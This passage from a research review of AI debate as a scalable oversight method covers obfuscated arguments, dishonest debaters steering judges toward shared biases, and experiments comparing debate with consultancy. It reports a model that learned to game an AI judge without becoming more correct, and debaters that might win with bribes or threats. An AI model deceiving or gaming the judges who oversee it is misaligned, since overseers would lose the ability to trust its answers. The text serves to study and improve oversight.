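Bob might be expected to mention whatever Alice leaves out, and human debates give this some support. In the study by Michael and colleagues, consultants quoted more new text per round than the two debaters together (402 characters against 362), yet judges were less accurate after consultancy. The researchers examined the wrong verdicts, about two dozen for each protocol. In 52% of the consultancy mistakes, the judge had failed to get key evidence out of a dishonest consultant. In debate, an opponent could supply such evidence, but in 46% of the debate mistakes the honest debater had not presented important evidence when it was needed.

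Skilled debaters would make fewer such mistakes, but they can run out of turns. Kovařík and Carey (2019), in *(When) Is Truth-telling Favored in AI Debate?*, analyse debates in which nobody lies and each turn reveals one true fact. If each debater has at least as many turns as there are relevant facts, the judge reaches the right answer, because either debater can lay out all of them. With even one turn too few, the judge is completely wrong in the worst case.

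Suppose Alice has to show that all twenty of a city's floodgates are sound, but she only has time for ten. If the council starts out thinking each gate is as likely to be faulty as sound, then even after she has shown that ten are sound, it will put the chance that all twenty are at less than one in a thousand, so Bob can win by keeping quiet. But this model assumes a naive judge. A sensible council would notice that Bob had every reason to point to a faulty gate and never did.

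It is harder to correct for a limit on citations when one side has a few strong pieces of evidence and the other has many weaker ones. For independent pieces of evidence, Kovařík and Carey express the judge's belief in log-odds, a scale on which strengths simply add up:

$$\text{belief} = \text{starting belief} + \text{evidence shown for} - \text{evidence shown against}$$

Suppose the council starts at fifty-fifty, which is 0 on this scale. Alice has only three citations, each of strength 1, and Bob has ten of strength 0.5. All the evidence adds up to 3 − 5 = −2, which gives Alice a 12% chance of being right. If each side can use only three citations, the total is 3 − 1.5 = 1.5, and her chance appears to be 82%. The limit reverses the verdict even though both sides argued honestly and used their best evidence.

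The reply therefore works when Bob knows the missing fact, can cite it, and has room and a reason to bring it up. The gauge's fifty-year record meets all these conditions. But if the city had installed its gauge only ten years ago, Bob could say that ten years is too short but couldn't show what a longer record would have revealed. He would also have nothing to cite if Alice had left out an experienced harbour pilot's unrecorded sense that the local currents are changing. And in the bridge debate, the side defending the bridge as safe has no reason to bring up whose neglect damaged it, because doing so wouldn't help its case.

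Irving and colleagues suggest zooming in on a debater's summary of the evidence, which makes some omissions easier to attack. If Alice has to state that her three records are the only relevant ones, Bob can refute her by producing a fourth, but only if someone kept that record.

### How a verified mark can make an inference look stronger

People may trust an argument more because it has sources, even if the sources do not support it. *Human Trust in AI Search* (Li and Aral, 2025) found in a randomised experiment with 4,927 American adults that reference links increased trust in AI search answers, and that invalid links increased it as much as valid ones. *Citations and Trust in LLM Generated Answers* (Ding, Facciani and colleagues, 2025) found that even random citations raised trust, although less than relevant ones. Participants in that study checked the citations on fewer than 10% of the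 answers that had them.

Readers who pay attention to sources are better at judging citations. Users of *Search Arena* (2025), a site for comparing AI search answers, rewarded irrelevant citations almost as much as supporting ones. But users of *SciArena* (2025), a similar site for questions about scientific literature, clearly preferred citations that were relevant and correctly attributed.

In the experiment closest to the problem in debate, *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (Chanda, Wies and colleagues, 2026), 46 physicians answered dermatology questions, saw an AI system's answer with its sources, rated whether the sources supported that answer, and could then change their own. Their accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%, but some physicians gave up correct answers when the AI system was wrong. In such cases, physicians who had been right kept their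 answer 23 of 25 times when no source seemed to support the system's answer, but only 8 of 23 times when at least one did. These numbers are small, and Chanda and colleagues did not assign the apparent support at random. Some wrong answers may have been more plausible, which would have made both the answers and their sources more convincing.

AI judges can make similar mistakes after checking the facts correctly. *Grounded but Not Immune* (2026) describes a judge that confirmed that a database transfer had moved all 200 rows, then failed the transfer because of a false "expert" note that it had gone wrong. In 89% to 100% of the cases where judges approved a wrong solution in the puzzle experiments by Elasky and colleagues, the judge accepted the debater's proposed rule and checked the debater's worked examples without testing the rule on the puzzle itself. A council would make much the same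 mistake if it verified Alice's ten-year record without asking why she chose ten years.

None of these experiments tested the verified mark. Researchers could do so by showing judges the same debate with and without the marks and counting how often they accept a conclusion that the quotations do not support. The design of the mark may matter too. In *To Believe or Not To Believe* (2026), people checking AI-generated answers relied too heavily on an AI explanation of whether a claim was supported, and became less accurate. People who saw the relevant passages instead were faster than those given the whole document and about as accurate. A debate protocol could show each quotation with its surrounding text and replace "verified" with a label such as "these words appear in the source".

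## What zooming in on one disputed step can still settle

Citations narrow a dispute by removing facts that neither side can deny. Zooming in narrows it deliberately, until only one small claim is left for the judge. Irving and colleagues illustrate this by counting prime numbers. Suppose Alice says that there are seven primes below 16. There are six (2, 3, 5, 7, 11 and 13), but the judge cannot count them all and can only add and test one number. Bob can still expose her by making her divide the range in half again and again:

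1. Alice says that four of her primes are below 8 and three are between 8 and 15. The judge checks that 4 + 3 = 7.
2. If the total is false, at least one half must be false. Bob disputes the upper half, which really contains two primes.
3. Alice says that there is one prime from 8 to 11 and two from 12 to 15. Bob disputes the two.
4. Alice says that there is one prime in 12–13 and one in 14–15. Bob disputes the one in 14–15.
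5. Alice says that 15 is prime. The judge finds that 15 = 3 × 5, and Bob wins.

Alice could have put her extra prime anywhere in the range, but one of her smaller counts has to include it. Doubling the range adds only one round, so a dispute about the primes below a billion takes about 30 rounds and still ends with checking whether one number is prime. If her total is correct, she can give correct figures in every round, and Bob has no false figure to challenge.

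The procedure works because if a total is wrong, at least one of its halves must be wrong, Bob can tell which, and the judge judges the last number correctly. On questions without ground truth, any of these conditions can fail.

### The general result

Irving and colleagues prove a much more general theorem. They replace the judge with a computer program that reads the question and the debate and returns true or false. The program must run in polynomial time, meaning its running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the length of its input. If both debaters always make the best possible move, a debate with such a judge can decide any problem in PSPACE, the class of problems that a computer can solve with a polynomial amount of memory, however long it takes. One example is working out who wins a game of Go with a limit on the number of turns. With one debater instead of two, the same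 judge could decide only problems whose solutions are quick to check.

When the judge is a person, *H* stands for whatever that person would conclude after reading the debate. For the theorem, a mathematician can choose an *H* that suits the problem, such as a test for primes, but nobody can choose the city council's *H*. If the sea-wall dispute ends with a question about how much to spend now to spare a future resident a flood, the debate can only show what the council's answers to such small questions imply for the wall. That could help a council whose opinion of the wall conflicts with its opinions about the costs and benefits, but it would not show that those opinions are right. Irving and colleagues call the results from complexity theory "analogies only" and leave the question of whether people judge well enough to be tested by experiment.

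### When the final step is a judgment

In the sea-level forecast, Alice and Bob narrowed much of their disagreement to whether the last ten years are a better guide than the last fifty. Suppose the council gets questions like this right 60% of the time, and the debaters made no mistakes in narrowing the disagreement. Its verdict on the forecast will also be right 60% of the time. More rounds will help only if they lead to a claim that the council can judge better. If Alice and Bob go on to argue about the harbour's currents, and the council gets that right 60% of the time too, its verdict on the forecast will be no more accurate.

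A majority vote among several judges may help, and Irving and colleagues suggest it as one remedy for biased judging. If 101 judges are each right 60% of the time and make their mistakes independently, the majority will be right about 98% of the time. But if they all make the same mistakes, perhaps because they all trust the same textbook, the majority will still be right only 60% of the time.

The verdict can also be less reliable than the judge's average accuracy on individual steps, because the debaters choose which step the judge decides. Suppose Alice correctly says that there are 25 primes below 100, and the judge classifies every number correctly except 91, which he mistakes for a prime although it is 7 × 13. A dishonest Bob can claim that Alice missed one, choose the half containing 91 each time the range is split, and win, even though the judge is wrong about only one number.

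### Small errors that add up

A false total must contain a false half only if "false" means not exactly right. Estimates are never exactly right, so the judge has to allow some margin. Suppose Alice estimates the yearly flood damage in 2100 by multiplying five figures: the number of floods, the area each one covers, the number of buildings per hectare, their average value, and the share of that value a flood destroys. She sets each figure 10% too high, so her result is 61% too high:

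$$1.1^5 \approx 1.61$$

That could easily decide whether the wall seems worth its cost. But whichever figure Bob disputes, the council will find that a careful engineer might have chosen it, so none of them looks like a lie. For the result to be accurate to within 10%, each figure would have to be accurate to within about 2%, and nobody can estimate the value of buildings in 2100 that precisely.

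Honest errors would do less damage, because some would be too high and others too low. If each figure were off by 10% in a random direction, the result would typically be off by about 20%. Bob's best reply is therefore that all five of Alice's figures are wrong in the same direction, but to show this he needs a neutral estimate of each.

How the parts combine also matters. If Alice had added five costs, each 10% too high, her total would be only 10% too high. Irving and colleagues say that zooming in on a summary of the evidence works perfectly when the considerations combine by a simple operation like addition, but may not give the right result in general.

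### Flaws that neither debater can find

Even when one of Alice's claims must be false, Bob may be unable to tell which. The 2018 theorem avoids this problem by assuming that both debaters have unlimited computing power. In *Debate update* (2020), Barnes and Christiano reported that in experiments where people debated physics problems, a dishonest debater could often construct an argument with a fatal error that was very hard to locate. They call this the obfuscated argument problem.

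Their simplest illustration uses RSA-2048, a 617-digit number made by multiplying two secret primes. A quick test shows that it has factors without revealing what they are. Suppose Alice says it has none, because there are no prime factors below some number *X* and none above it. Bob knows that at least one of these claims is false, but if he could reliably tell which, he could factor the number. Alice can split each range again, and Bob will be no better off.

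Barnes and Christiano doubt that this particular argument would fool a judge, because it looks so different from the honest one. They are more worried about the physics arguments, which have no obvious giveaway. The dishonest debater chooses a claim that would support the wrong answer and has about an even chance of being true, asserts it, and defends it in the same way. In a version that uses formal logic, the number of claims doubles each round, but only one is false. After ten rounds, a judge who checks one claim at random has a 1 in 1,024 chance of finding the error.

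An honest argument can also be long and depend on every step. The judge then has to tell an argument with no wrong steps from one with very few. In one honest physics argument, the debaters had written out about 30 claims and were less than halfway through. Their largest disagreement on any of the smallest claims was over whether its probability was about 100% or 96%. To favour the honest side, the judge often had to be at least 99% confident. Judges who are right 60% of the time could not make such fine distinctions.

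### Writing out the whole argument

One response is to make Alice write out the entire argument, so the judge only has to check the step Bob disputes. *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, 2023) shows that this keeps the work manageable for both the honest debater and the judge, even if the dishonest debater has unlimited computing power. The paper treats human judgment as an oracle, a black box that answers questions but takes effort to consult. The judge needs to consult it only a fixed number of times, however long the argument is.

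The drawback is that Alice's argument must be one that people could have checked in full, given enough time. *Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments* explains that a computation may be short for an AI system but far too long to write out in steps that people can judge.

In the basic version, the oracle always gives the same answer to the same question. People are less consistent, so Brown-Cohen and colleagues also allow the answers to vary. In their example, an AI system reviews studies on whether caffeine helps students learn, and has to exclude any with clear methodological flaws. Alice excludes one and says that three-quarters of human raters would call it flawed. If Bob objects, the judge asks a sample of raters, and Alice wins if the result is close enough to three-quarters. Alice only has to predict what people would say, so nobody has to establish whether the study really is flawed.

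For this to work, small errors in her predictions must not grow too much. The proof limits the growth with a number *K*:

$$\text{change in the final probability} \le K \times \text{largest change in any human probability}$$

Alice's flood estimate has a similar sensitivity of about 5, because raising all five figures by 1% raises the result by about 5%. The number of ratings needed grows with the square of *K*. With the paper's constants, even *K* = 1 requires Alice to be accurate to within 1 part in 600, and testing a single step takes about 20 million ratings. The theorem shows that this number does not grow with the length of the argument, but it is far too large for practical use.

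This version also handles chance events, which the 2018 procedure could not. Irving and colleagues had shown how to debate a simulation by repeatedly halving it. Alice gives the state at the midpoint and the end, Bob says which half is wrong, and they repeat this on the disputed half until one step remains. But this works only if each step has a single possible outcome. Suppose Alice simulates ten years of sea levels and gives every year a rise in the top fifth of the normal range. No single year looks suspicious, but if the years are independent, the chance of ten in a row is about 1 in 10 million. Bob could point to the unlikely average, but Irving and colleagues doubt that such a sign always exists.

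In doubly-efficient debate, Alice states the odds at each step, and each debater supplies a random number. The two numbers determine the outcome, so Alice can no longer choose the weather. If Bob disputes her odds, the judge tests them by sampling. But the next ten years of a real harbour will happen only once, so the judge can sample only a model or people's opinions.

Uncertain claims also make it harder to decide who won. Barnes and Christiano consider a claim with a 98% chance of being true. If the winner is whoever gave the actual outcome the higher probability, a debater who says 99.99% will beat one who says 98% in 98 cases out of 100. Barnes and Christiano therefore use a scoring rule that penalises overconfidence enough that honest probabilities score best on average. To apply the rule, someone has to find out whether the claim was true.

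### Arguments that can survive a few mistakes

Other protocols let Alice leave most of her argument unwritten, but they restrict the kinds of argument she can use. *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) no longer requires Bob to find the error. Alice, the prover, breaks her claim into smaller ones, and Bob, the estimator, says how likely each is to be true. Alice then picks a claim for which she thinks his estimate is too high or too low, and they continue with that claim. She earns points along the way for predicting how his estimates will change. At the end, a person rules on the last claim, and Alice earns points if Bob was wrong in the direction she predicted.

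Suppose one of ten claims is false and neither debater knows which. Bob can give each claim a 90% chance of being true. Alice knows that all ten estimates are off, since nine claims are true and one is false, but she cannot tell which estimate is too high. If she picks a claim, it is probably true, and Bob's estimate for a true claim is off by only 10 percentage points, so she gains little.

Unfortunately, Bob can also use small doubts about many claims to defeat an honest Alice. She can be sure of winning only if her argument is stable, which the paper defines using a number *ρ*. If each smaller claim has at most a probability *ε* of being wrong, then

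$$\text{probability that the conclusion is wrong} \le \rho \times \varepsilon$$

For example, suppose two-thirds of the studies of a drug have favourable results, and the conclusion is that a majority do. A sixth of all the studies, or a quarter of the favourable ones, would have to fail to overturn it. The conclusion is therefore at most four times as likely to fail as the individual studies, and *ρ* is 4. If a conclusion requires 20 claims to all be true, *ρ* is 20.

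The protocol rejects unstable arguments even if they are correct, because it can't distinguish them from obfuscated ones. This makes it less useful but not less safe, since an honest Bob can still beat a dishonest Alice on average. The guarantee applies to the average over many questions, so the judge may still be wrong about a particular one. Mathematical proofs are often unstable because every line matters, and Brown-Cohen and colleagues suggest having a computer check those separately. Their original definition of stability contained an error that invalidated the main theorem, which they fixed in a July 2026 version.

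*How to Have a Sensitive Debate* builds on prover-estimator debate and has a simpler protocol with a guarantee for every question. Bob can win immediately by showing that Alice's argument is too sensitive to small errors. If she says that 50 out of 99 papers support her claim, a single bad paper could overturn it, and Bob would have to check all 50. If she says that 66 do, but fewer than half really do, at least 17 of the 66 must be false. Bob can pick one of the 66 at random, without knowing which are false, and have about a 1 in 4 chance of picking a false one.

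The chance of catching Alice falls with each added level. If reaching a claim that a person can judge takes three such levels, Bob may have only a 1 in 64 chance of catching her in a single debate, and it would take about 190 debates to have a 95% chance of catching her at least once. The paper proves that no protocol can do substantially better if it treats human judgment as a black box and makes no other assumptions.

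The proof assumes that the human rulings at the bottom are correct. If they are, an honest Alice never loses, so a single loss in the 190 debates would prove her answer wrong. But if people get 1% of the rulings wrong at random, she would lose at least once 85% of the time. The judge could forgive a few losses, but would then need more debates to distinguish her from a liar. Systematic errors are worse. With three levels of two-thirds majorities, wrong rulings on about 1 in 64 of the supporting claims could overturn a true conclusion if they fell in the worst places.

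In *How to Avoid Debate*, Chen, Kalai and Xi (2026) deal with human error more directly and drop the second debater. A single AI system presents its argument, and the judge spot-checks the human answers it relies on. This works if changing a small fraction of those answers would not change the conclusion. Chen and colleagues argue that any conclusion based on human judgment should meet this condition, because people make mistakes. Researchers could often meet it by rephrasing questions or asking several people.

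If a conclusion can withstand changes to 5% of the answers, it can be false only if more than 5% of them are false. Checking 59 answers at random would then find at least one false answer 95% of the time. The full protocol also has to verify that the AI system asked the right questions. Asking several people reduces random mistakes, but not those that most people share.

The protocols require different things of the human answers:

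| Protocol | Human answers | Other main conditions |
|---|---|---|
| Halving | Consistent | Both debaters can find any error |
| Doubly-efficient, fixed answers | Consistent | Alice can write out the whole argument |
| Doubly-efficient, varying answers | May vary, but with stable probabilities that Alice predicts within a margin | Small errors do not grow too much |
| Prover-estimator | Consistent, and known to an honest Alice | The argument is stable |
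| Sensitivity-based | Consistent, and known to an honest Alice | The argument is stable |
| Spot checks without a debate | Consistent, though a small fraction may be mistaken | The conclusion survives changes to that fraction |

Each proof defines the right answer to the large question by what people say about the small ones, without comparing their answers to an independent truth, so any consistent answer counts as correct in the mathematics. A council that always undervalued future residents would satisfy the requirement, and the debate would carry that bias into the decision about the wall.

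### Judgments that do not split into parts

Barnes and Christiano distinguish step-by-step reasoning from knowledge that people or AI systems gain by seeing many examples. For instance, an experienced physicist may sense that an approach to a problem will get messy, but be unable to explain why to someone who has not solved hundreds of similar problems. Barnes and Christiano think experts are often justified in being 90% confident in an answer without being able to give an argument that a layperson could check.

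A harbour pilot's sense that the currents are changing is similar. Alice could break it down into claims about wind, tide and depth, but the pilot did not reach the judgment that way, so the council could check every claim without learning whether the pilot is right. A debate about how often the pilot had been right about such changes before would probably be more useful, if anyone kept a record.

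A related problem is that the claims in an argument can each be acceptable but together give a misleading impression. Barnes and Christiano therefore add a question to each round about which answer is better given everything both sides have said. Bob can dispute the answer to that question instead of any single claim. This lets him object that a flood plan is unfair as a whole even though he accepts each part, but the council still has to judge whether the whole plan is fair.

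Lechner, Pathak and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Theory of Learnability via Debate*, think advanced AI systems will probably differ from people more in what they have learned about the world than in how much they can compute. If so, much of what these systems know may be hard to debate in small steps.

### When the debaters have to learn the judge's standard

Most of the theory also assumes that the debaters already know how the judge will rule. Lechner and colleagues study what happens when the debaters have to find out. In their model, Alice and Bob debate a series of questions before a judge with a fixed standard, which also determines the right answers. The debaters know a set of standards that the judge might have, but not which one the judge uses. After each debate they see the verdict, but they never learn the right answer.

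Competition can prevent debaters from learning to give wrong answers. In one example, Alice and Bob debate the same question repeatedly, and Alice chooses between two answers and two arguments. With the strong argument, the judge gives the right verdict whatever Bob replies. With the weak one, Bob's reply decides the verdict. Alice does not know which argument is strong, so she keeps any combination that wins and drops any that loses. If Bob always opposes her, she loses 1.5 times on average before she finds the right combination. If he always gives way, she has a 1 in 4 chance of starting with the wrong answer and the weak argument, in which case she wins every debate and never corrects her mistake.

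The usual objective gives Bob no reason to oppose Alice. It measures how many debates he would lose in the worst case, where Alice has the right answer and the strong argument every time, so he loses them all whatever he does. Lechner and colleagues propose counting only the losses he could have avoided, which solves the problem in this example but not in general. In another example, debaters who compete under the improved objective can still be wrong half the time, while debaters who cooperate to learn the judge's standard make at most one mistake.

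Incorrect verdicts are particularly harmful to learning, even when the debaters cooperate. Suppose the best possible learner would make *d* mistakes with a perfect judge. Lechner and colleagues prove that in some cases, *k* incorrect verdicts can cause a number of mistakes proportional to *d* × *k*. In ordinary learning, where the learner is shown the answers and *k* of them are wrong, mistakes grow roughly in proportion to *k* alone. So if *d* is 10, a wrong verdict could do ten times as much damage as a wrong answer, up to a constant factor.

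All these results assume that the judge has a fixed standard to learn. A council that is still deciding how much it owes to future residents may not have one yet, and the debate may change what it decides.

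## What decides the verdict when the judge cannot check

Debaters sometimes narrow their dispute to a claim the judge cannot check, and the judge still has to pick a winner. Suppose Alice and Bob now disagree only about whether the harbour's currents are changing, and nobody has measured them. The council members judging the debate can rely on what they already believed. They can also consider whether each side's account is consistent, which debater seems to know the subject, and whether Bob ever answered Alice's main objection, though good writing will probably sway them too.

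### What the judge still has to go on

A judge's prior belief is only as reliable as the experience behind it. A councillor who has sailed in the harbour for thirty years may be right about the currents without the debaters' help. But judges will usually have little experience with the questions that researchers intend debate for. Irving and colleagues ask whether Bob could ever win if Alice opens with a falsehood that the judge already believes. People tend to accept an argument because they believe its conclusion, whether or not the conclusion follows, which is known as belief bias. Bob's rebuttal may also depend on premises that both debaters accept but the judge does not. In the story debates run by Michael and colleagues, the dishonest debater had appealed to a mistaken intuition held by the judge in 29% of the wrong verdicts.

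A judge can catch some false claims by checking for contradictions. If Alice contradicts herself, at least one of her statements is false, and the council can see this without knowing anything about currents. But she can be consistent and still be wrong, just as a liar can consistently maintain that a hidden coin landed tails.

Ambiguous words can hide a contradiction. *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* (Buhl, Pfau and colleagues, 2025), which sets out what a developer would have to show before relying on debate, warns that a debater could define the same term differently in different parts of an argument. Alice might count any water over the quay as a flood when she estimates how often floods happen, but only water inside houses when she estimates the damage each flood does. A judge who rules on only one of those estimates would not notice the change in definition. Some protocols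 therefore allow cross-examination, in which Bob can question a saved copy of Alice from earlier in the debate.

The judge also has to reason well enough to use what the debaters point out. *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs* examines 24 debates that its strongest AI judge got wrong. Twelve were about logic puzzles, and in 11 of those the judge itself made a logical error, often after the honest debater had identified the flaw. The other twelve were about common falsehoods. In six of them, the question was ambiguous and the dishonest debater persuaded the judge to accept the reading that suited its answer.

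Apparent expertise and style are weaker signs. *Cognitive Science*, a research agenda from the UK's AI Security Institute, notes that non-experts can use the tone, confidence or crispness of an expert's message to judge how far to trust it, and asks whether similar signals exist for AI models. Among people, these signs probably work because bluffing is difficult and experts who bluff lose their reputation. An AI debater can write with equal assurance for either side. In the detective-story debates by Liu and colleagues, manipulative styles helped whichever side used them. Appeals to careful reasoning can also mislead. In Rahman and colleagues' COVID-19 sessions, consultants arguing for the wrong answer appealed to critical thinking somewhat more often than those arguing for the right one, according to two AI models that classified their persuasion strategies.

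AI judges may be especially open to skilled advocacy. In Legal Futures' *Groundbreaking test finds AI judges "too persuadable"*, Oisin Suttle of Maynooth University says the arguments put to AI judges substantially shaped their legal conclusions.

An unanswered objection is the one sign of error that only debate provides. Suppose a debater who is right answers a strong objection 90% of the time, and a debater who is wrong answers one 60% of the time. If Bob gives no answer, the odds that he is right fall to a quarter of what they were (10% against 40%). If he does answer, they rise only by half (90% against 60%). The council therefore learns more from silence than from a reply, but it will learn nothing from either if debaters who are wrong become good enough to answer 90% of objections too.

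In consultancy, there is no second debater to raise objections. Khan and colleagues explain that a judge who sees no contrary evidence cannot tell whether the consultant is honest and has none to show, or is dishonest and hiding it. But a second debater helps only if the judge is paying attention. In 38% of the wrong verdicts in the debates run by Michael and colleagues, the judge had missed a clear argument by the honest side.

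### Ten little-known technologies

Carro and colleagues tested how prior beliefs affect verdicts when the judge cannot look anything up. They wrote 100 pairs of statements, one true and one false, about ten technologies and discoveries that few people follow closely, such as mirror-image molecules and controlled nuclear fusion. Claude Opus 4.5 played both debaters, and each debater had three turns of up to 100 words. The debaters had no source that the judge lacked. The researchers told participants not to consult the internet, chatbots or books.

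Each participant first chose between two general statements, for example that people had or had not built aircraft that could reliably fly faster than sound. They then chose between two specific statements, such as that the United States in the 1970s had banned supersonic passenger flights, which constrained an existing market, or that it had paid for exploratory research and concluded that such flights were not viable. Anyone who thinks the aircraft never existed will naturally prefer the second statement.

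The participant then read a debate about the specific statements and chose again. In this example, the first debater cited Concorde, which entered service in 1976, and the second argued that nobody can ban something that doesn't exist. A judge who remembers Concorde can settle the matter at once, but the debaters sound equally sure to a judge who doesn't.

The five experiments with people produced 507 judgments. In the main comparison, 92 people judged a debate and 80 judged a consultancy. The overall rise from 41.3% to 57.6% after debate was statistically significant, and the slight fall after consultancy was not. The judges' general beliefs made a large difference:

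| General belief at the start | Accuracy before and after debate | Accuracy before and after consultancy |
|---|---|---|
| True | 61.7% → 70.2% | 60.4% → 58.3% |
| False | 20.0% → 44.4% | 37.5% → 34.4% |

After debate, 19 judges moved from the wrong answer to the right one and 4 moved the other way. After consultancy, 16 moved to the right answer and 18 to the wrong one. Judges with a false general belief gained most from debate, but they had the most room to improve, and they were still wrong more often than right. Neither group's gain was significant on its own.

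The debate group also happened to start out much less accurate than the consultancy group. In the final verdicts, 53 of 92 judges were right after debate and 39 of 80 after consultancy. Chance would produce a gap like this about one time in four. The experiment is therefore better evidence that debate corrected judges' mistakes than that it left them more accurate than consultancy would have.

The correction may extend to related questions. In another experiment, 89 people read a debate on one question and then answered a different one about the same technology. They were right 58.4% of the time, about as often as people who answered the debated question, but their accuracy was not significantly better than guessing.

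Consultancy raised average confidence from 57.4 to 73.4 on a 100-point scale but did not improve accuracy. Debate raised average confidence less, from 58.2 to 67.9, and confidence after a debate was a useful guide to accuracy. Of all the people who answered a question after reading a debate about it, 61.3% were right, compared with 75.0% of those whose confidence was at least 85. A supervisor could therefore accept only the confident verdicts, but at that threshold would have to discard nearly three-quarters of all verdicts.

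### AI judges with a belief in their instructions

AI judges usually knew more about these technologies than the human judges did. When its instructions gave it no belief, GPT-5.2 rose from 84.9% to 90.4% after debate, a significant gain. Claude Sonnet 4 fell from 85.3% to 79.0%, but neither this change nor those of three other commercial models were significant. Gemma-3-4B, a small open model, fell from 72.3% to 47.5%.

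Carro and colleagues imitated judges with prior beliefs by instructing the models to hold either the true or the false general belief. Debate pushed Claude Sonnet 4 further towards whichever belief it had. Its accuracy rose from 91.4% to 93.4% with the true belief and fell from 13.1% to 8.1% with the false one. These changes were too small to be significant on their own, but the same pattern appeared in all seven experiments with panels of AI judges. With the false belief, GPT-5.2's accuracy fell further, from 16.7% to 5.6%, while Gemini 2.5 Pro's rose from 3.5% to 20.2%.

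Consultancy had the reverse effect on Claude. Its accuracy fell from 92% to 75% when it held the true belief and rose from 11% to 21% when it held the false one, which suggests that Claude tended to defer to a lone advocate. When there were two advocates, one always agreed with it.

It is hard to know how much this resembles a person's belief. Each model had instructions to answer from its assigned perspective but to change its mind if the debate gave strong enough reasons. A model that kept its false belief may have given the first instruction more weight. Its confidence was little help in detecting this. In the panels, agreeing with the assigned belief added 10.0 points to a judge's confidence, while being correct added only 3.5.

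The order of the arguments affected some models more than debate did. Llama-3.1-8B, with no assigned belief, was right 83.3% of the time when the case for the true statement came first and 42.4% when it came second. Claude showed no such effect. In an earlier study where the debaters spoke in turn, Carro and colleagues found a bias towards the second speaker.

### COVID-19 claims

Rahman and colleagues tested debate and consultancy on COVID-19, a subject many people have strong feelings about. They screened 650 candidates and chose 68 judges, half with mainstream views about the disease and half with sceptical ones. The judges assessed 121 factual claims, such as that homemade cloth masks block fewer germs than surgical ones. GPT-4o played the debaters and the consultant, and cited sources. Each session took about 11 minutes and had three rounds, in which the judge could ask questions. There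 were 448 debate sessions and 448 consultancy sessions.

| Starting views | Accuracy before and after debate | Accuracy before and after consultancy |
|---|---|---|
| Mainstream | 64.2% → 71.1% | 63.4% → 55.9% |
| Sceptical | 62.0% → 69.0% | 59.3% → 64.3% |

Rahman and colleagues report that debate beat consultancy by 15.2 percentage points for mainstream judges and by 4.7 points for sceptical judges, though the second difference was not significant. Both groups gained about 7 points of accuracy from debate. The margins differ because consultancy made mainstream judges less accurate and sceptical judges more accurate. The two groups started out almost equally accurate, so a person's general views on COVID-19 were a poor guide to whether they would get a particular claim right.

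Consultants changed judges' minds more than debates did, often for the worse. Consultants who were right won over judges who had started out wrong 74.7% of the time, while consultants who were wrong won over judges who had started out right 50.7% of the time. Consultants were thus more persuasive when they were right, even without an opponent, but the difference was far too small to make relying on a single adviser safe. Mainstream judges switched from a correct answer to an incorrect one in 22.9% of consultancy sessions, compared with 8.6% of debates.

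The results partly answer Irving and colleagues' question about a judge who already believes a falsehood. Judges who were wrong and had little confidence in their answer switched to the right one in 61.5% of debates. Those who were wrong and confident (70 or more out of 100) did so in 33.3%.

Judges also had a better sense of their own accuracy after debate than after consultancy. Rahman and colleagues measured this with the Brier score, the mean squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, where lower is better. Judges scored 0.231 after debate and 0.335 after consultancy. Answering "50%" every time would score 0.25, which is better than the judges did after consultancy.

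AI judges that imitated the individual participants reached up to 78.5% accuracy after debate, compared with 70.1% for the participants themselves. This contrasts with the models in the technology study that retained false beliefs, perhaps because the assigned beliefs there did more to override the models' existing knowledge. Rahman and colleagues also tested claims about climate change, but only with AI judges, so their evidence about people comes entirely from COVID-19 claims.

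Both studies show how prior beliefs affect verdicts, but because they used questions with known answers, they cannot show how accurate verdicts are on questions that have no answer. Without an answer key, Carro and colleagues would have known that 23 of 92 judges changed their answer after debate and 34 of 80 after consultancy, but not that most of the first group had corrected a mistake or that the second group had on balance gained nothing. They add that the subjects on which people hold the strongest beliefs, such as divisive political ones, often have no ground truth.

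### Random errors and shared errors

A judge can be wrong at random, through a moment's inattention, or systematically, through a belief or habit that most judges share. Voudouris, Roberts-Gaal and colleagues, in *AI alignment is a human problem*, count biased judgment and limited expertise among the main bottlenecks in human supervision. As with the majority vote among 101 judges, averaging scores removes only the random errors:

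$$\text{average score} = \text{true lead} + \text{shared bias} + \text{average random error}$$

Suppose judges score debates on a 100-point scale, and the honest debater deserves to win by 5 points. Each judge's score is off by a random amount, typically 20 points. In one case the judges have no shared bias, and in the other they all lean 8 points towards the dishonest side. If the random errors follow a bell curve, the honest debater's chances of winning are:

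| Number of judges | No shared bias | Shared bias of 8 points |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 60% | 44% |
| 100 | 99% | 7% |
| 400 | Almost 100% | 0.1% |

When judges share a bias against the honest side that is larger than its true lead, adding judges makes the verdict worse, because the honest side could win only through random error, and more judges average that error out. The same applies to a model that learns from many debates. Buhl and colleagues expect random errors to cancel out during training and worry only about systematic ones.

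AI judges also make systematic errors. *SLMJury* (2026), which tested small language models as judges, found that 60% to 65% of its three best judges' mistakes were wrong answers they accepted, and the rest were right answers they rejected.

A shared error also gives debaters something to exploit. *Dodging systematic human errors in scalable oversight*, a post by UK AISI, states the usual hope about judges as an assumption about *H*, the human judge:

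$$\Pr_{x \sim \mu}\left[H(x) \text{ is wrong}\right] \le \varepsilon$$

Here *x* is a question drawn from some collection *μ*, and *ε* is a small fraction. Even if this holds, a debater can steer the debate towards the exceptions, as Bob did with the number 91. A council that is right on 99% of the questions it normally gets could therefore be wrong in nearly every debate.

Researchers call this judge hacking. *More Convincing, Not More Correct* (Zhou, 2026) reports an example without a debate, in which a model was trained on mathematics problems against an AI judge that had no answer key. During training, the share of its answers that the judge accepted rose from 72% to 94%, while the share that were correct stayed at 20%. Kovařík and Carey point out that a debater could also exploit weaknesses that are not intellectual, winning with a bribe or a threat that it has no power to carry out,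 as long as the judge believes it.

### Juries and other remedies

One proposed remedy is a jury whose members make different mistakes. Voudouris, Witte and Akata argue for this in *Judge hacking in recursive debate protocols* (2026), but warn that a jury cannot correct a bias its members share. Carro and colleagues tested the idea by combining the verdicts of 72 groups of three human judges, with each group having read the same debate. A majority vote was right 62.5% of the time, and 65.3% when more confident judges' votes counted for more.

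Most of that accuracy came from groups in which at least two members started with the true general belief. Their majority votes were right 83.3% of the time, compared with 41.7% for groups in which at least two started with the false one. A supervisor without an answer key would not know which kind of group gave the verdict.

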